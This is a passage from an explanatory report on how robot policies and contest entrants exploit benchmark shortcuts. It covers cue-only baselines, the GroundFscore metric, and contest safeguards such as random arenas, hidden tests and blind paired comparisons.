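Researchers were already using such baselines in 2018. In the EmbodiedQA benchmark, a simulated robot starts somewhere in a house and gets a question, such as what colour the car is. It has to find the car and then answer. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2018) describes programs that answered from the question alone. One looked up the most similar question in the training data and gave its most common answer. Another turned each word into a list of numbers, averaged the lists and learned which answer went with each average.

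The table shows the share of correct answers. *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (Wu, Jiang and Yang, 2019) gives the figure for the word-averaging program and the starting distances in metres.

| Program | Start 0.9 m from the object | 5.4 m | 11 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Most similar training question | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Average of the question's words | 50% | 50% | 50% |
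| Best robot that moved and looked | 54% | 46% | 44% |

The best robot beat the word-averaging program only when it started almost next to the object. The houses in the test were new, but 927 of the 933 test questions also appeared in training. The benchmark's makers had already removed the questions with the most predictable answers, but many of the remaining questions still had one answer that was usually right. The word-averaging program did badly only on questions about what was on or next to something, which were rare in training, and it got 9% of those right.

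How well the robots seemed to perform depended heavily on the baseline. A score of 44% looks good compared with the 17% from always giving the most common answer, but poor compared with the 50% from a program that never enters the house.

A cue-only baseline shows that the score can be reached without looking, but not that the robots reached it that way. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared how far each program moved towards the object. Starting 11 metres away, the best earlier robot ended 1.7 metres closer, and their own ended 2.4 metres closer. They list the word-averaging program as ending 0.4 metres further away, which they treat as random movement. So the robots could navigate to some extent, though their answers did not show it. But most of them probably stopped too far away to see the object and had to guess from the question too.

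In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) extended the idea to three benchmarks. They retrained each published network with one of its inputs replaced by zeros. In one benchmark, a robot follows written directions through photographs of real homes. For the other two, EmbodiedQA and the similar IQUAD, they tested navigation and question answering separately. To test answering, they gave the program the views or object locations that a perfect search would have provided. The table shows success rates in homes and scenes not used for training.

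| Input | Following directions | EmbodiedQA answers | IQUAD answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and images | 19.6% | 64.0% | 88.3% |
| Words only | 22.1% | 48.8% | 41.7% |
| Images only | 16.6% | 44.2% | 43.5% |
| Simple baseline | 16.3% | 19.8% | 41.7% |

The robot following directions did slightly better without its camera. Another version received no directions or images, only its previous move and a list of the moves now available. It succeeded 17.1% of the time, still beating a baseline that walked in a random direction. Routes through homes seldom turn left straight after turning right, and a network can learn such regularities.

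The direction-following result depended on how the robots were trained. In the main comparison, training always moved the robot along the correct route. When Thomason and colleagues instead let the robot choose its own moves during training and learn from where they led, the complete robot scored 21.8% and the one without images only 13.9%. A baseline can therefore look strong because the complete system was poorly trained.

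IQUAD's makers arranged the objects at random so that neither the question nor the picture would be enough on its own, and both reduced programs did little better than guessing. A cue-only baseline can thus be evidence that a benchmark lacks a suspected shortcut.

These researchers retrained their networks, so their results concern what the training data makes possible. To learn what an existing policy uses, a tester has to leave the policy as it is and change its input. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) did this with four recent robot policies, replacing either the object's name or the whole instruction with a random sentence.

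### Familiar parts in new combinations

A policy may fail on a blank image or a nonsensical instruction simply because it has never seen one. Testers can avoid this problem by using new combinations of familiar objects, places and words. LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus mostly introduce unfamiliar conditions, such as a moved camera, so their results can be harder to interpret.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes a test that combined colours and positions in new ways. A simulated arm had to pick up one of two objects, identified in the instruction by either colour or position. All the objects and positions had appeared in training, so the models had already learned the movements. But in training the word "red" had been paired with a downward movement, and in the test the red object was at the top. The table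 shows how often each model grasped the right object. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red", now at the top | "Blue", now at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

GR00T-N1.6 followed the position words perfectly but chose the correct colour only 5% of the time. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the low score strongly suggests that the model had learned to treat "red" as a cue to move down. Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object whatever the instruction, which made it appear to understand "red".

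π0.5's results were close to guessing, and it often stopped moving early. Xu and colleagues suggest that two cues were cancelling each other out. The word "red" called for a downward movement and the image for an upward one. Policies of this kind output continuous movements, so if one cue contributes 5 cm per second down and the other 5 cm per second up, the arm stays where it is until random variation in the output tips it one way. The explanation is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis and did not test it directly.

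The rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 trials each. If so, none of π0.5's four results clearly differs from guessing, while GR00T-N1.6's results on colour are clearly worse than guessing.

Testers can also combine learned steps in a new sequence. The three models learned to pack a burger and then fries, and a burger and then a drink. They succeeded at these sequences in 40% to 75% of trials. When told to pack fries and then a drink, they succeeded in at most 15% of trials and tended to begin with the burger.

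*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) set up the scene for one task, such as pressing a stapler, but gave the instruction for another task with the same object, such as moving it. In 100 trials, an ordinary trained version of π0.5 did the task the scene was set up for 52 times and the task in the instruction only 36 times.

### GroundFscore

A policy could pass a test with distracting objects by ignoring its camera. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced GroundFscore to avoid rewarding this. To score high, a policy must change its action when relevant evidence changes and keep it the same when something irrelevant changes.

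Researchers can test for shortcuts by making two kinds of edit to a policy's input from a recorded situation. A null edit should not affect the action, and a causal edit should change it by a known amount.

| Input | Null edit | Causal edit |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Add an object away from the arm's path | Move the target |
| Instruction | Reword it | Name a different object |
| Arm's own state | Reach the same pose by a different path | Make the gripper close on nothing |

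To find the correct change for a causal edit, Liu and colleagues compare two expert recordings that start from the same state, one with the original condition and one with the edited condition. They then calculate two numbers for each type of input:

*R* = average of (size of the policy's change after a null edit / size of the correct action)

*S* = average of (the policy's change in the correct direction after a causal edit / size of the correct change).

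Both are limited to the range from 0 to 1, and the score combines them as

GroundFscore = 2*S*(1 − *R*) / (*S* + 1 − *R*).

Suppose the correct action is a 10 cm movement. Adding an irrelevant cup to the image changes the policy's movement by 2 cm, so *R* is 0.2. When the target moves 4 cm left, the policy shifts its movement 3 cm left, so *S* is 0.75. The score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.8 / 1.55 ≈ 0.77.

A policy that ignores the input never moves when it shouldn't, so *R* is 0, but *S* and the score are also 0. A policy that reacts fully to every edit, relevant or not, has *R* and *S* equal to 1 and also scores 0. An ordinary average of *S* and 1 − *R* would give each policy 0.5.

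In trials on a real arm, removing the wrist camera reduced how often π0.5 went for a distracting object from 68% to 12%, but it also reduced how often π0.5 selected the requested object from 88% to 48%. Its GroundFscore for images fell from 0.28 to 0.16.

GroundFscore can be calculated from recordings alone, without robot trials. To test whether it predicts how a robot behaves, Liu and colleagues trained 36 versions of π0.5 and compared each version's score with how often it failed in trials designed to expose shortcuts. On a scale where 1 means that a measure ranks the versions perfectly, GroundFscore reached 0.72 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.86) and ordinary task success reached 0.31.

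This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one task, picking up objects and placing them in containers. The edits and the robot trials also cover closely related shortcuts, so the correlation does not show that the score would reveal other kinds. Liu and colleagues call the score "a diagnostic, not a certificate of task competence".

### Watching the robot and reading the code

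Some shortcuts become obvious when a person watches the robot. Xu and colleagues trained π0.5 on a real arm to put a lemon and then a mangosteen into a basket. When they took the mangosteen away, the robot packed the lemon and then closed its gripper where the mangosteen should have been. All the available fruit was in the basket by then, so a program that checked only the basket could have recorded a success.

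In another trial, the lemon was already in the basket and the robot froze. The researchers think the image indicated a half-finished task, while the arm's resting position indicated the start. The freeze pointed to this conflict, which the robot's success rate alone would not have revealed.

Observers can also miss a visible cue. People who watched Pfungst work with Hans noticed Pfungst's head movements only if they already knew about them, however closely they looked.

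Reading the code can reveal a possible shortcut without running a trial. Monaci and colleagues found that FGPrompt's program never used the file that would have switched sliding off, and Singh and Kanjilal found that LIBERO-PRO's software could give the robot an outdated instruction. In a hand-written robot program, a reader can look for the line that turns the robot towards the light. A learned policy consists of millions or billions of numbers instead, so a reader can see from the code which inputs it receives but not which ones it relies on.

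### Cues that nobody suspected

Most of these tests can find only a cue that somebody has thought of. Even a tester who suspects the right sense may try the wrong signal. Schillings, who often questioned Hans successfully, tried to disturb the horse with various movements and concluded that it was not using visual signs. But only upward movements made Hans stop tapping. Moving the head sideways or reaching into a pocket full of carrots had no effect. A negative result therefore rules out only the specific change tested.

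Testing one cue at a time can also miss a shortcut if the robot can use another cue instead. If a generator hums beside the lamp at the exit, a robot might be able to follow either the light or the sound. It would still get out with only the lamp or only the generator switched off, so the tester would have to switch off both at once to reveal the shortcut.

Testing every combination of suspected cues quickly becomes impractical. With ten cues, changing one at a time takes 11 sets of trials, including one with nothing changed. At 20 trials per set and six minutes per trial, that is 22 hours. Testing all 1,024 combinations would take 2,048 hours.

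A tester can look for unsuspected cues by running the robot in the kind of place the test is supposed to represent, as Kadian and colleagues did when they compared a simulator with a real room. A large fall in success there suggests that something is wrong, but someone still has to work out which cue is missing. If the new place contains the same cue, the robot will still succeed and the shortcut will remain hidden.

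## How organisers prevent shortcuts

Contest organisers usually have to deal with shortcuts before any robot has run, whereas a laboratory can move a cue, such as a lamp, and run the robot again. Organisers can vary the arena, keep the test secret, remove a cue or have other people run the trials, but each measure blocks only some shortcuts.

### Varying the arena

After losing to open-loop robots, Croxell and colleagues recommended that organisers withhold the arena's exact dimensions, place objects at random and allow more time for sensing and decisions. A stored command to drive two metres is useless if teams don't know how long the table is, and random placement forces a robot to search. RoboFest, a student contest, already withheld its arena dimensions from teams until the event.

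Croxell and colleagues offered a project from their robotics course as a model. A 3-metre-square arena represents a warehouse after an earthquake. Students know the original layout but not where the obstacles and victims are. Their robot has 15 minutes to explore, signal when it finds a victim and mark the place on a map. Coloured landmarks and tone emitters help it correct its estimate of its position.

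Because the victims in this arena are placed at random, a robot that replays stored movements would fail. But every victim wears a red uniform, so a robot could find them all, wherever they are placed, by driving towards anything red.

The World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing used random placement in August 2026. Sun (2026), in *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG*, describes a firefighting event that the organisers had moved from a model room to a real fire station. Each robot had 30 minutes to do three things:

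- find two simulated hazardous substances, placed at random, and send back images so that the judges could check what they were;
- find and close three open valves of different types, selected at random;
- find a fire and an extinguisher, and put the fire out.

Selecting valves at random is a weaker safeguard than placing objects at random. If a station had twelve valves in fixed positions, a team could store all twelve positions and have the robot check which valves were open. Neither safeguard stops a person from searching for the robot. Sun describes team members in virtual-reality headsets adjusting their robots remotely shortly before their runs. The same equipment lets an operator guide a robot in real time, so an operator could use it during a run to find the valves wherever they were.

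Three of the 12 teams that competed on the Sunday finished. The Tiangong team's robot completed only one of the three tasks. Rain and changing light interfered with the robots' vision, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from the random placement.

### How many arenas are enough

Suppose a shortcut works in a share *q* of all possible arenas, and the organisers test each robot in *n* arenas chosen independently. The probability that the shortcut works in all of them is

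*q* × *q* × … × *q* = *q*ⁿ.

The table shows the chance of succeeding in every arena for two shortcuts and for a robot that has the intended ability but fails 5% of the time for ordinary reasons, such as a slipping wheel.

| Number of arenas | Shortcut that works in 60% | Shortcut that works in 90% | Able robot, 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 8% | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 35% | 60% |
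| 20 | less than 0.01% | 12% | 36% |

Five arenas are usually enough to expose the weaker shortcut. Organisers would need 29 arenas to bring the stronger shortcut's chance of passing below 5%, but with that many, the able robot would pass only 23% of the time.

Organisers can be fairer to the able robot by allowing one failure. If a robot must succeed in at least nine of ten arenas, the able robot passes 91% of the time, the weaker shortcut 5% and the stronger shortcut 74%. Random variation is therefore a poor defence against a shortcut that works nearly everywhere, although such a shortcut also does less harm.

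The formula also assumes that the arenas are independent, but the same few people build them all, often from the same parts and with the same habits. If they put a lamp at every exit, the lamp follower succeeds in every arena. If an organiser has a 60% chance of choosing a style of arena that suits a shortcut, and uses the chosen style for all five arenas, the shortcut has a 60% chance of passing them all, compared with 8% if the style were chosen separately for each arena.

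An organiser who knows about a shortcut can build an arena where it must fail, as Billingsley did when he moved the micromouse goal to the centre of the maze. One such arena can prevent the shortcut more effectively than twenty random ones, but it only works against that shortcut.

### A route released two hours before the start

The US military's research agency, DARPA, held races for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in 2004 and 2005. It wanted vehicles that could drive fast over unfamiliar ground. Teams could have practised on the route if they had known it early, so the agency planned to reveal it only two hours before the start.

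According to Techdirt's *DARPA Grand Challenge Maps Revealed* (2004), all the potential routes for the 2004 race became public more than two months beforehand, for safety reasons. Some contestants were angry, and a company offered to survey every route with lasers and cameras. Team Overbot's *Public document archive* lists the maps, which came from the Bureau of Land Management, the agency in charge of the land. The early release seems to have helped nobody much, since the best vehicle covered about 7 miles of the 142-mile course.

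The organisers were stricter in 2005. In its report to Congress, DARPA (2006) writes that it barred teams from the area around the route starting on 29 July and told them the general location in August so they could book travel. Teams received the exact 132-mile route two hours before their scheduled start.

Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* describes how teams used those two hours. The route was a computer file of 2,935 GPS points, on average 72 metres apart, with speed limits and the width of the permitted corridor. Many teams copied the file to their vehicles unchanged, but Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team had 21 people waiting in a mobile office, including 13 route editors and three speed setters.

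The Red Team's software laid the route over a database of satellite and aerial photographs, height maps and laser scans. The team had collected the scans by driving nearly 3,000 miles around the Mojave. The software then drew a smooth path and calculated a safe speed for each curve. Editors adjusted the path section by section, moving it away from cliff edges and marking gates and washed-out ground as places to slow down. At least four people checked every section.

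The Red Team's leader also set a target time for each of its two vehicles, and the software adjusted their speeds to match. Sandstorm finished in about 7 hours and 4 minutes, close to its target of 7 hours. H1ghlander had a target of about 6 hours and 18 minutes but took about 7 hours and 15 minutes. They came second and third, behind Stanford University's Stanley, which took 6 hours and 53 minutes.

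Sandstorm's time suggests that people had decided much of its driving before it set off. Gutierrez, Galatali and colleagues (2005) acknowledged this in *Preplanning for high performance autonomous traverse of desert terrain*, writing that good human drivers choose their line and speed by reading the terrain, and that robots did not yet do so without advance planning.

The planning broke no rule, since vehicles had to be autonomous only on the course. Whether it was a shortcut is unclear. DARPA chose the route to represent military supply missions, and an army would normally have satellite photographs and time to study them, but it would be less likely to have laser scans of roads in enemy territory.

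Planning by hand may not have made much difference to the result. Team Overbot (2005), a rival, had dismissed it before the race, pointing out that Carnegie Mellon's vehicle had crashed three times in eight miles in 2004 despite such planning. In 2005, three vehicles from other teams also completed the course. The head of the Stanford team thought one of Stanley's main advantages was that it could speed up when its camera detected smooth road ahead.

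The points in the file were probably more useful. Team Overbot reported that Team DAD had privately admitted that its vehicle simply followed the line between the points as closely as it could in 2004. No other vehicle got as far without crashing. Like the route points in the CARLA driving simulator, DARPA's points gave directions but also showed a vehicle where to drive. The 2005 qualifying course included a tunnel that blocked the satellite signal, so a vehicle could not rely on the points alone.

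DARPA left much less time for planning at its next race, the Urban Challenge of 2007, in which vehicles drove through traffic on a former air base. Teams received a map of the roads two days ahead, but DARPA gave them the ordered list of checkpoints only five minutes before launch. A team of 21 people can do 42 hours of work in two hours, but less than two hours of work in five minutes. The vehicles also shared the roads with 30 cars driven by professionals, whose movements teams could not plan for. Six of the 11 finalists finished.

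### Hidden tests in a simulator

Organisers can keep tests secret more easily in simulated contests, because they do not have to close off a physical site. In the Animal-AI Olympics of 2019, entrants could practise in the simulated arena with the objects it might contain, but the organisers hid the tests. They based the tests on experiments with animals, where researchers have long had to control for unintended cues. For example, an animal that gets round a barrier to reach food may have noticed where the opening is, or may just have learned to turn left. Experimenters can tell which by moving the opening to the right.

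The BEHAVIOR Challenge, run from Stanford University, tests a simulated two-armed robot on household tasks such as cooking a meal. The 2025 challenge had 50 tasks, and BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) lists 100 for the second year. For each task, entrants get 200 recordings of a person controlling the robot. The main score, Q, gives partial credit, so a robot that meets three of a task's four goal conditions scores 0.75.

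In 2025, the organisers of the BEHAVIOR Challenge published ten arrangements of each task for testing and kept another ten secret. The arrangements differed in the positions of the objects and the robot. BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025) gives provisional results for the five teams that the organisers tested on both sets.

| Team | Tasks completed, public | Tasks completed, hidden | Q, public | Q, hidden |
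|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 11.2% | 12.4% | 0.261 | 0.260 |
| Comet | 14.4% | 11.4% | 0.183 | 0.251 |
| SimpleAI Robot | 14.0% | 10.8% | 0.194 | 0.159 |
| The North Star | 12.8% | 7.6% | 0.170 | 0.120 |
| Embodied Intelligence | 6.2% | 5.2% | 0.111 | 0.095 |

Robot Learning Collective had the fourth-highest completion rate in the public arrangements but the highest in the hidden ones. The North Star's successes fell from 64 to 38 in 500 attempts, a bigger drop than chance would normally produce. Adjusting its policy to suit the public arrangements would lead to a fall like this, but the table can't establish that the team did so. The smaller falls could be due to chance. Comet's Q rose by more than a third even though its completion rate fell.

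A hidden arrangement is a good test of whether a robot has memorised where things stand, but it tests little else, as the winning team acknowledged in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025). The sequence of actions stayed mostly the same as in the recordings, and the hidden set contained no new tasks, no unfamiliar kinds of object and no test of language understanding.

The winners' policy does not take the instruction as input, according to Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*. Each task has its own learned code, a list of numbers that identifies the task. This was a reasonable design for a contest with a fixed list of tasks. But the policy cannot follow an instruction for a task outside the list, so the hidden test could not have measured that ability.

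The rules became stricter in 2026. BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) announced that hidden-test scores would decide the final ranking of the teams it tested. It hid the public scores during the last week of submissions to discourage what it called "leaderboard farming". It also banned teams from running the same arrangement repeatedly and submitting the best attempt.

Both practices can raise a score without improving the robot. If a policy has a 12% chance of success on every attempt, and its team runs each arrangement five times and keeps the best result, the apparent success rate is 1 − 0.88⁵ = 47%. Repeated submissions have a smaller effect. If a team submits 20 equally good versions, each tested in 500 attempts, the best score will be nearly three percentage points too high on average through luck alone.

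The organisers had only enough computing power to run the hidden test on the top few entries. Larchenko and colleagues came ninth, so their Q of 0.446 comes from their own runs on the public arrangements. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), from the second-placed team, reports the team's own public results and the organisers' hidden results separately. Readers of the full leaderboard therefore have to check whether each team's score comes from its own public runs or the organisers' hidden test.

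Larchenko and colleagues' 2026 entry also shows how a team can practise without seeing the test. For 14 tasks where their policy was weak, they handed control to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. It practised beforehand in training arrangements, where it could save the scene, retry a difficult step and check which goal conditions it had met. During the test, it worked from its saved notes and conversation but did not have those tools.

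Such notes could easily have contained a routine that worked in only one room, so the team tested the model in training arrangements it had not seen. It succeeded on 8 of 17 first attempts. On the 14 tasks in the contest's public arrangements, its average Q was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the policy. The team had picked tasks on which the policy was weak, so the difference is larger than it would be across all 100 tasks.

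### Removing a cue

When organisers know which cue causes the problem, they can remove it, as Habitat's organisers did when they switched off sliding. But entrants may have come to depend on the cue, so RoboCup's Legged League, in which four-legged robots played football, ran a separate trial first. The robots used coloured markers around the field to work out where they were. RoboCup (2003) announced that the markers would be removed in future, and set a challenge that year to test how robots managed without them.

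Each robot started at a random position and had three minutes to visit five random locations. It received their coordinates in a file but could not see them on the field. At each location it had to stop and wag its tail for three seconds. The referee then checked which of three circles lay under the middle of its body, and awarded three points for the 5 cm circle, two for the 10 cm circle and one for the 15 cm circle. A robot could wag its tail only five times, so it could not collect points by signalling all over the field.

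The organisers left the coloured goals in place, so a robot could still tell which end it was facing and estimate its distance from a goal by how large the goal looked. The challenge therefore tested whether robots could manage with fewer landmarks rather than none.

NASA removed a cue for a different reason in its Sample Return Robot Challenge, which asked robots to find samples and bring them back without human control. RoboticsTomorrow's *NASA-Worcester Polytechnic Institute Centennial Challenge to be held at WPI June 5-7* (2013) lists crossing varied terrain "without the aid of GPS or other Earth-based systems" among the challenge's aims. Mars has no navigation satellites, so a robot that relied on them in the competition could not have navigated the same way there.

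The University Rover Challenge, for student-built Mars rovers, is less strict. In its answers to teams for the 2023 competition, it allowed GPS but turned down satellite internet as "not quite in the spirit of the competition", although both depend on satellites around the Earth. Allowing GPS is reasonable if the contest is mainly about building and operating a rover, but it makes a good result weak evidence that the rover could find its way on Mars.

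Organisers can also allow a beacon if the robot brings it. UCF's *2026 NASA International Lunabotics Championship FAQ* (2026) permits visual markers for navigation as long as they fit within the robot's payload allocation. A robot that carries its own markers could also use them on the Moon, so they are not a shortcut.

A rule can also penalise an aid instead of banning it, as the 2026 Beijing half-marathon did when it multiplied remotely controlled robots' times by 1.2. Remotely controlled and autonomous robots can then compete together, but the organisers have to guess how large the penalty should be.

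### Blind comparisons

The person running a trial can influence it, as von Osten did with Clever Hans. A research group testing its own robot can also choose tasks that suit it, even without meaning to. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, describe a system that guards against both. It compares policies for robot arms at seven universities and other academic institutions:

1. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and supplies only their network addresses, so the evaluator doesn't know whose they are.
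2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction.
3. The two policies attempt the task one after the other, from starting conditions that the evaluator matches as closely as possible.
4. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains why.

A team can't prepare for a particular table, because nobody knows the task until the evaluator invents it. The evaluator judges only what the robot does, which avoids a repeat of the 1992 dispute about rewarding a robot for its program.

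The server then has to turn the comparisons into a ranking. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each policy an ability, *a* or *b*, and assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

If A's ability is higher by 1, A should win 73% of the time. This assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions, which is untrue when evaluators choose their own tasks. Atreya and colleagues therefore divide the tasks into types of different difficulty and use

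probability that A beats B = Σ *v*ₜ × *A*ₜ × (1 − *B*ₜ),

where *v*ₜ is the share of tasks of type *t*, and *A*ₜ and *B*ₜ are the chances that each policy succeeds at that type. The formula counts the cases in which A succeeds and B fails. On a task where A succeeds 70% of the time and B 40%, this happens in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of comparisons, and the reverse in 12%. On an easy task with success rates of 98% and 95%, the figures are about 5% and 2%, so most comparisons reveal little about which policy is better. The software estimates the types and their difficulty from the evaluators' preferences alone.

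Evaluators made 612 comparisons among seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, Atreya and colleagues also ran every policy on every task, which took 4,284 attempts. The paired comparisons produced a ranking closer to this full ranking than conventional testing did. This is good evidence that a sample of varied tasks can stand in for the whole set, but weaker evidence that the ranking would hold elsewhere, because the full ranking used the same tasks, evaluators and type of robot.

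*RoboColosseum* (2026) identifies two limits of RoboArena: it uses only one type of robot arm, and its open-ended design makes it hard to run controlled experiments that change a single factor. A policy could rely on something all these arms share, such as the wrist camera's view, and still rank highly. Paired comparisons also show only which policy is better, so if all seven policies ignored half of every instruction, the ranking would look the same as if none did.

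RoboColosseum's open track also uses paired comparisons, and it can direct trials to the pairs of policies whose relative ranking is least certain. This saves robot time but does not make a shortcut that the policies share easier to detect.

### What prevention costs

Random arenas make luck matter more. Suppose half of all arenas are easy and half are hard, and two equally good robots each get three at random. In 22% of contests, one robot will get at least two more easy arenas than the other. Organisers can avoid this by giving everyone the same arenas, but teams that run later can then learn from the earlier runs. In one of its 2003 challenges, RoboCup used the same random starting positions for every team and required teams to hand in their programs on memory sticks before the first robot ran.

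Organisers of small contests may find such precautions hard to keep up. Fox (2006), in *Finding the “Right” Robot Competition*, describes events that Macalester College ran for nearby colleges. The organisers built the arena from materials kept in Macalester's robotics laboratory, so the host's students could use the arena beforehand. They limited teams to Lego robots for fairness, but the colleges had different sensors and controllers, and Fox still found the robots hard to compare.

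Changing the test also makes it harder to measure progress. Habitat's best score fell sharply in 2020, but several rules had changed at once, so the drop does not show that robots had become worse at navigation. The BEHAVIOR Challenge reduced this problem by keeping its first 50 tasks when it added 50 more. On the old tasks, Larchenko and colleagues' policy improved from 0.260 to 0.371, even though the time limit had fallen from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time. This comparison is still inexact because the organisers had updated the simulator.

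Keeping a real course secret is expensive. DARPA spent about $7.8 million on the 2005 race, plus the $2 million prize, and needed more than 200 staff in the final two weeks. It would have spent much of the $7.8 million even if it had published the route, because that sum covered the whole event, including safety and vehicle tracking.

Simulated tests are far cheaper, but their cost depends on the system being tested. Larchenko and colleagues could run their learned policy ten times on each of the 100 tasks in about 20 hours, using eight machines, for about $300. GPT-6 Astra cost tens of dollars per attempt and typically took 17 times longer than real time. At $30 an attempt, testing it ten times on each of 14 tasks would cost $4,200. The organisers allowed up to 10.85 hours for one attempt at the longest task, which helps explain why they could give only a few teams a hidden test.

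A test can also become so hard that it no longer distinguishes the entrants. Almost a dozen teams entered NASA's first Sample Return Robot Challenge in 2012, and according to NASA only one qualified to compete for the $1.5 million in prizes. In 2013, NASA awarded $5,000 to one team for completing the first level. The challenge banned GPS, but that was only one of several difficulties, so these results don't show how much the ban contributed to the low success rate.

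Making the task easier can bring back the original problem. Fox found it difficult to design tasks that Lego robots could manage but that still required any artificial intelligence. At Macalester's third contest, a race around an irregular circuit, a completely mechanical robot with no program beat every other entry.

Partial credit helps organisers keep a hard task and still rank the entrants. Five of the 18 teams in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge never completed a task, but one of them still earned a little credit. When no vehicle finished DARPA's 2004 race, DARPA could still compare them by distance, and in 2005 all but one of the 23 vehicles went farther than the best vehicle had in 2004. But each part that earns credit needs its own protection against shortcuts. If a kitchen task has four goal conditions and one requires only pressing a switch that is always in the same place, a robot that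 has memorised the switch's position scores 0.25 on every attempt without finding or recognising anything.
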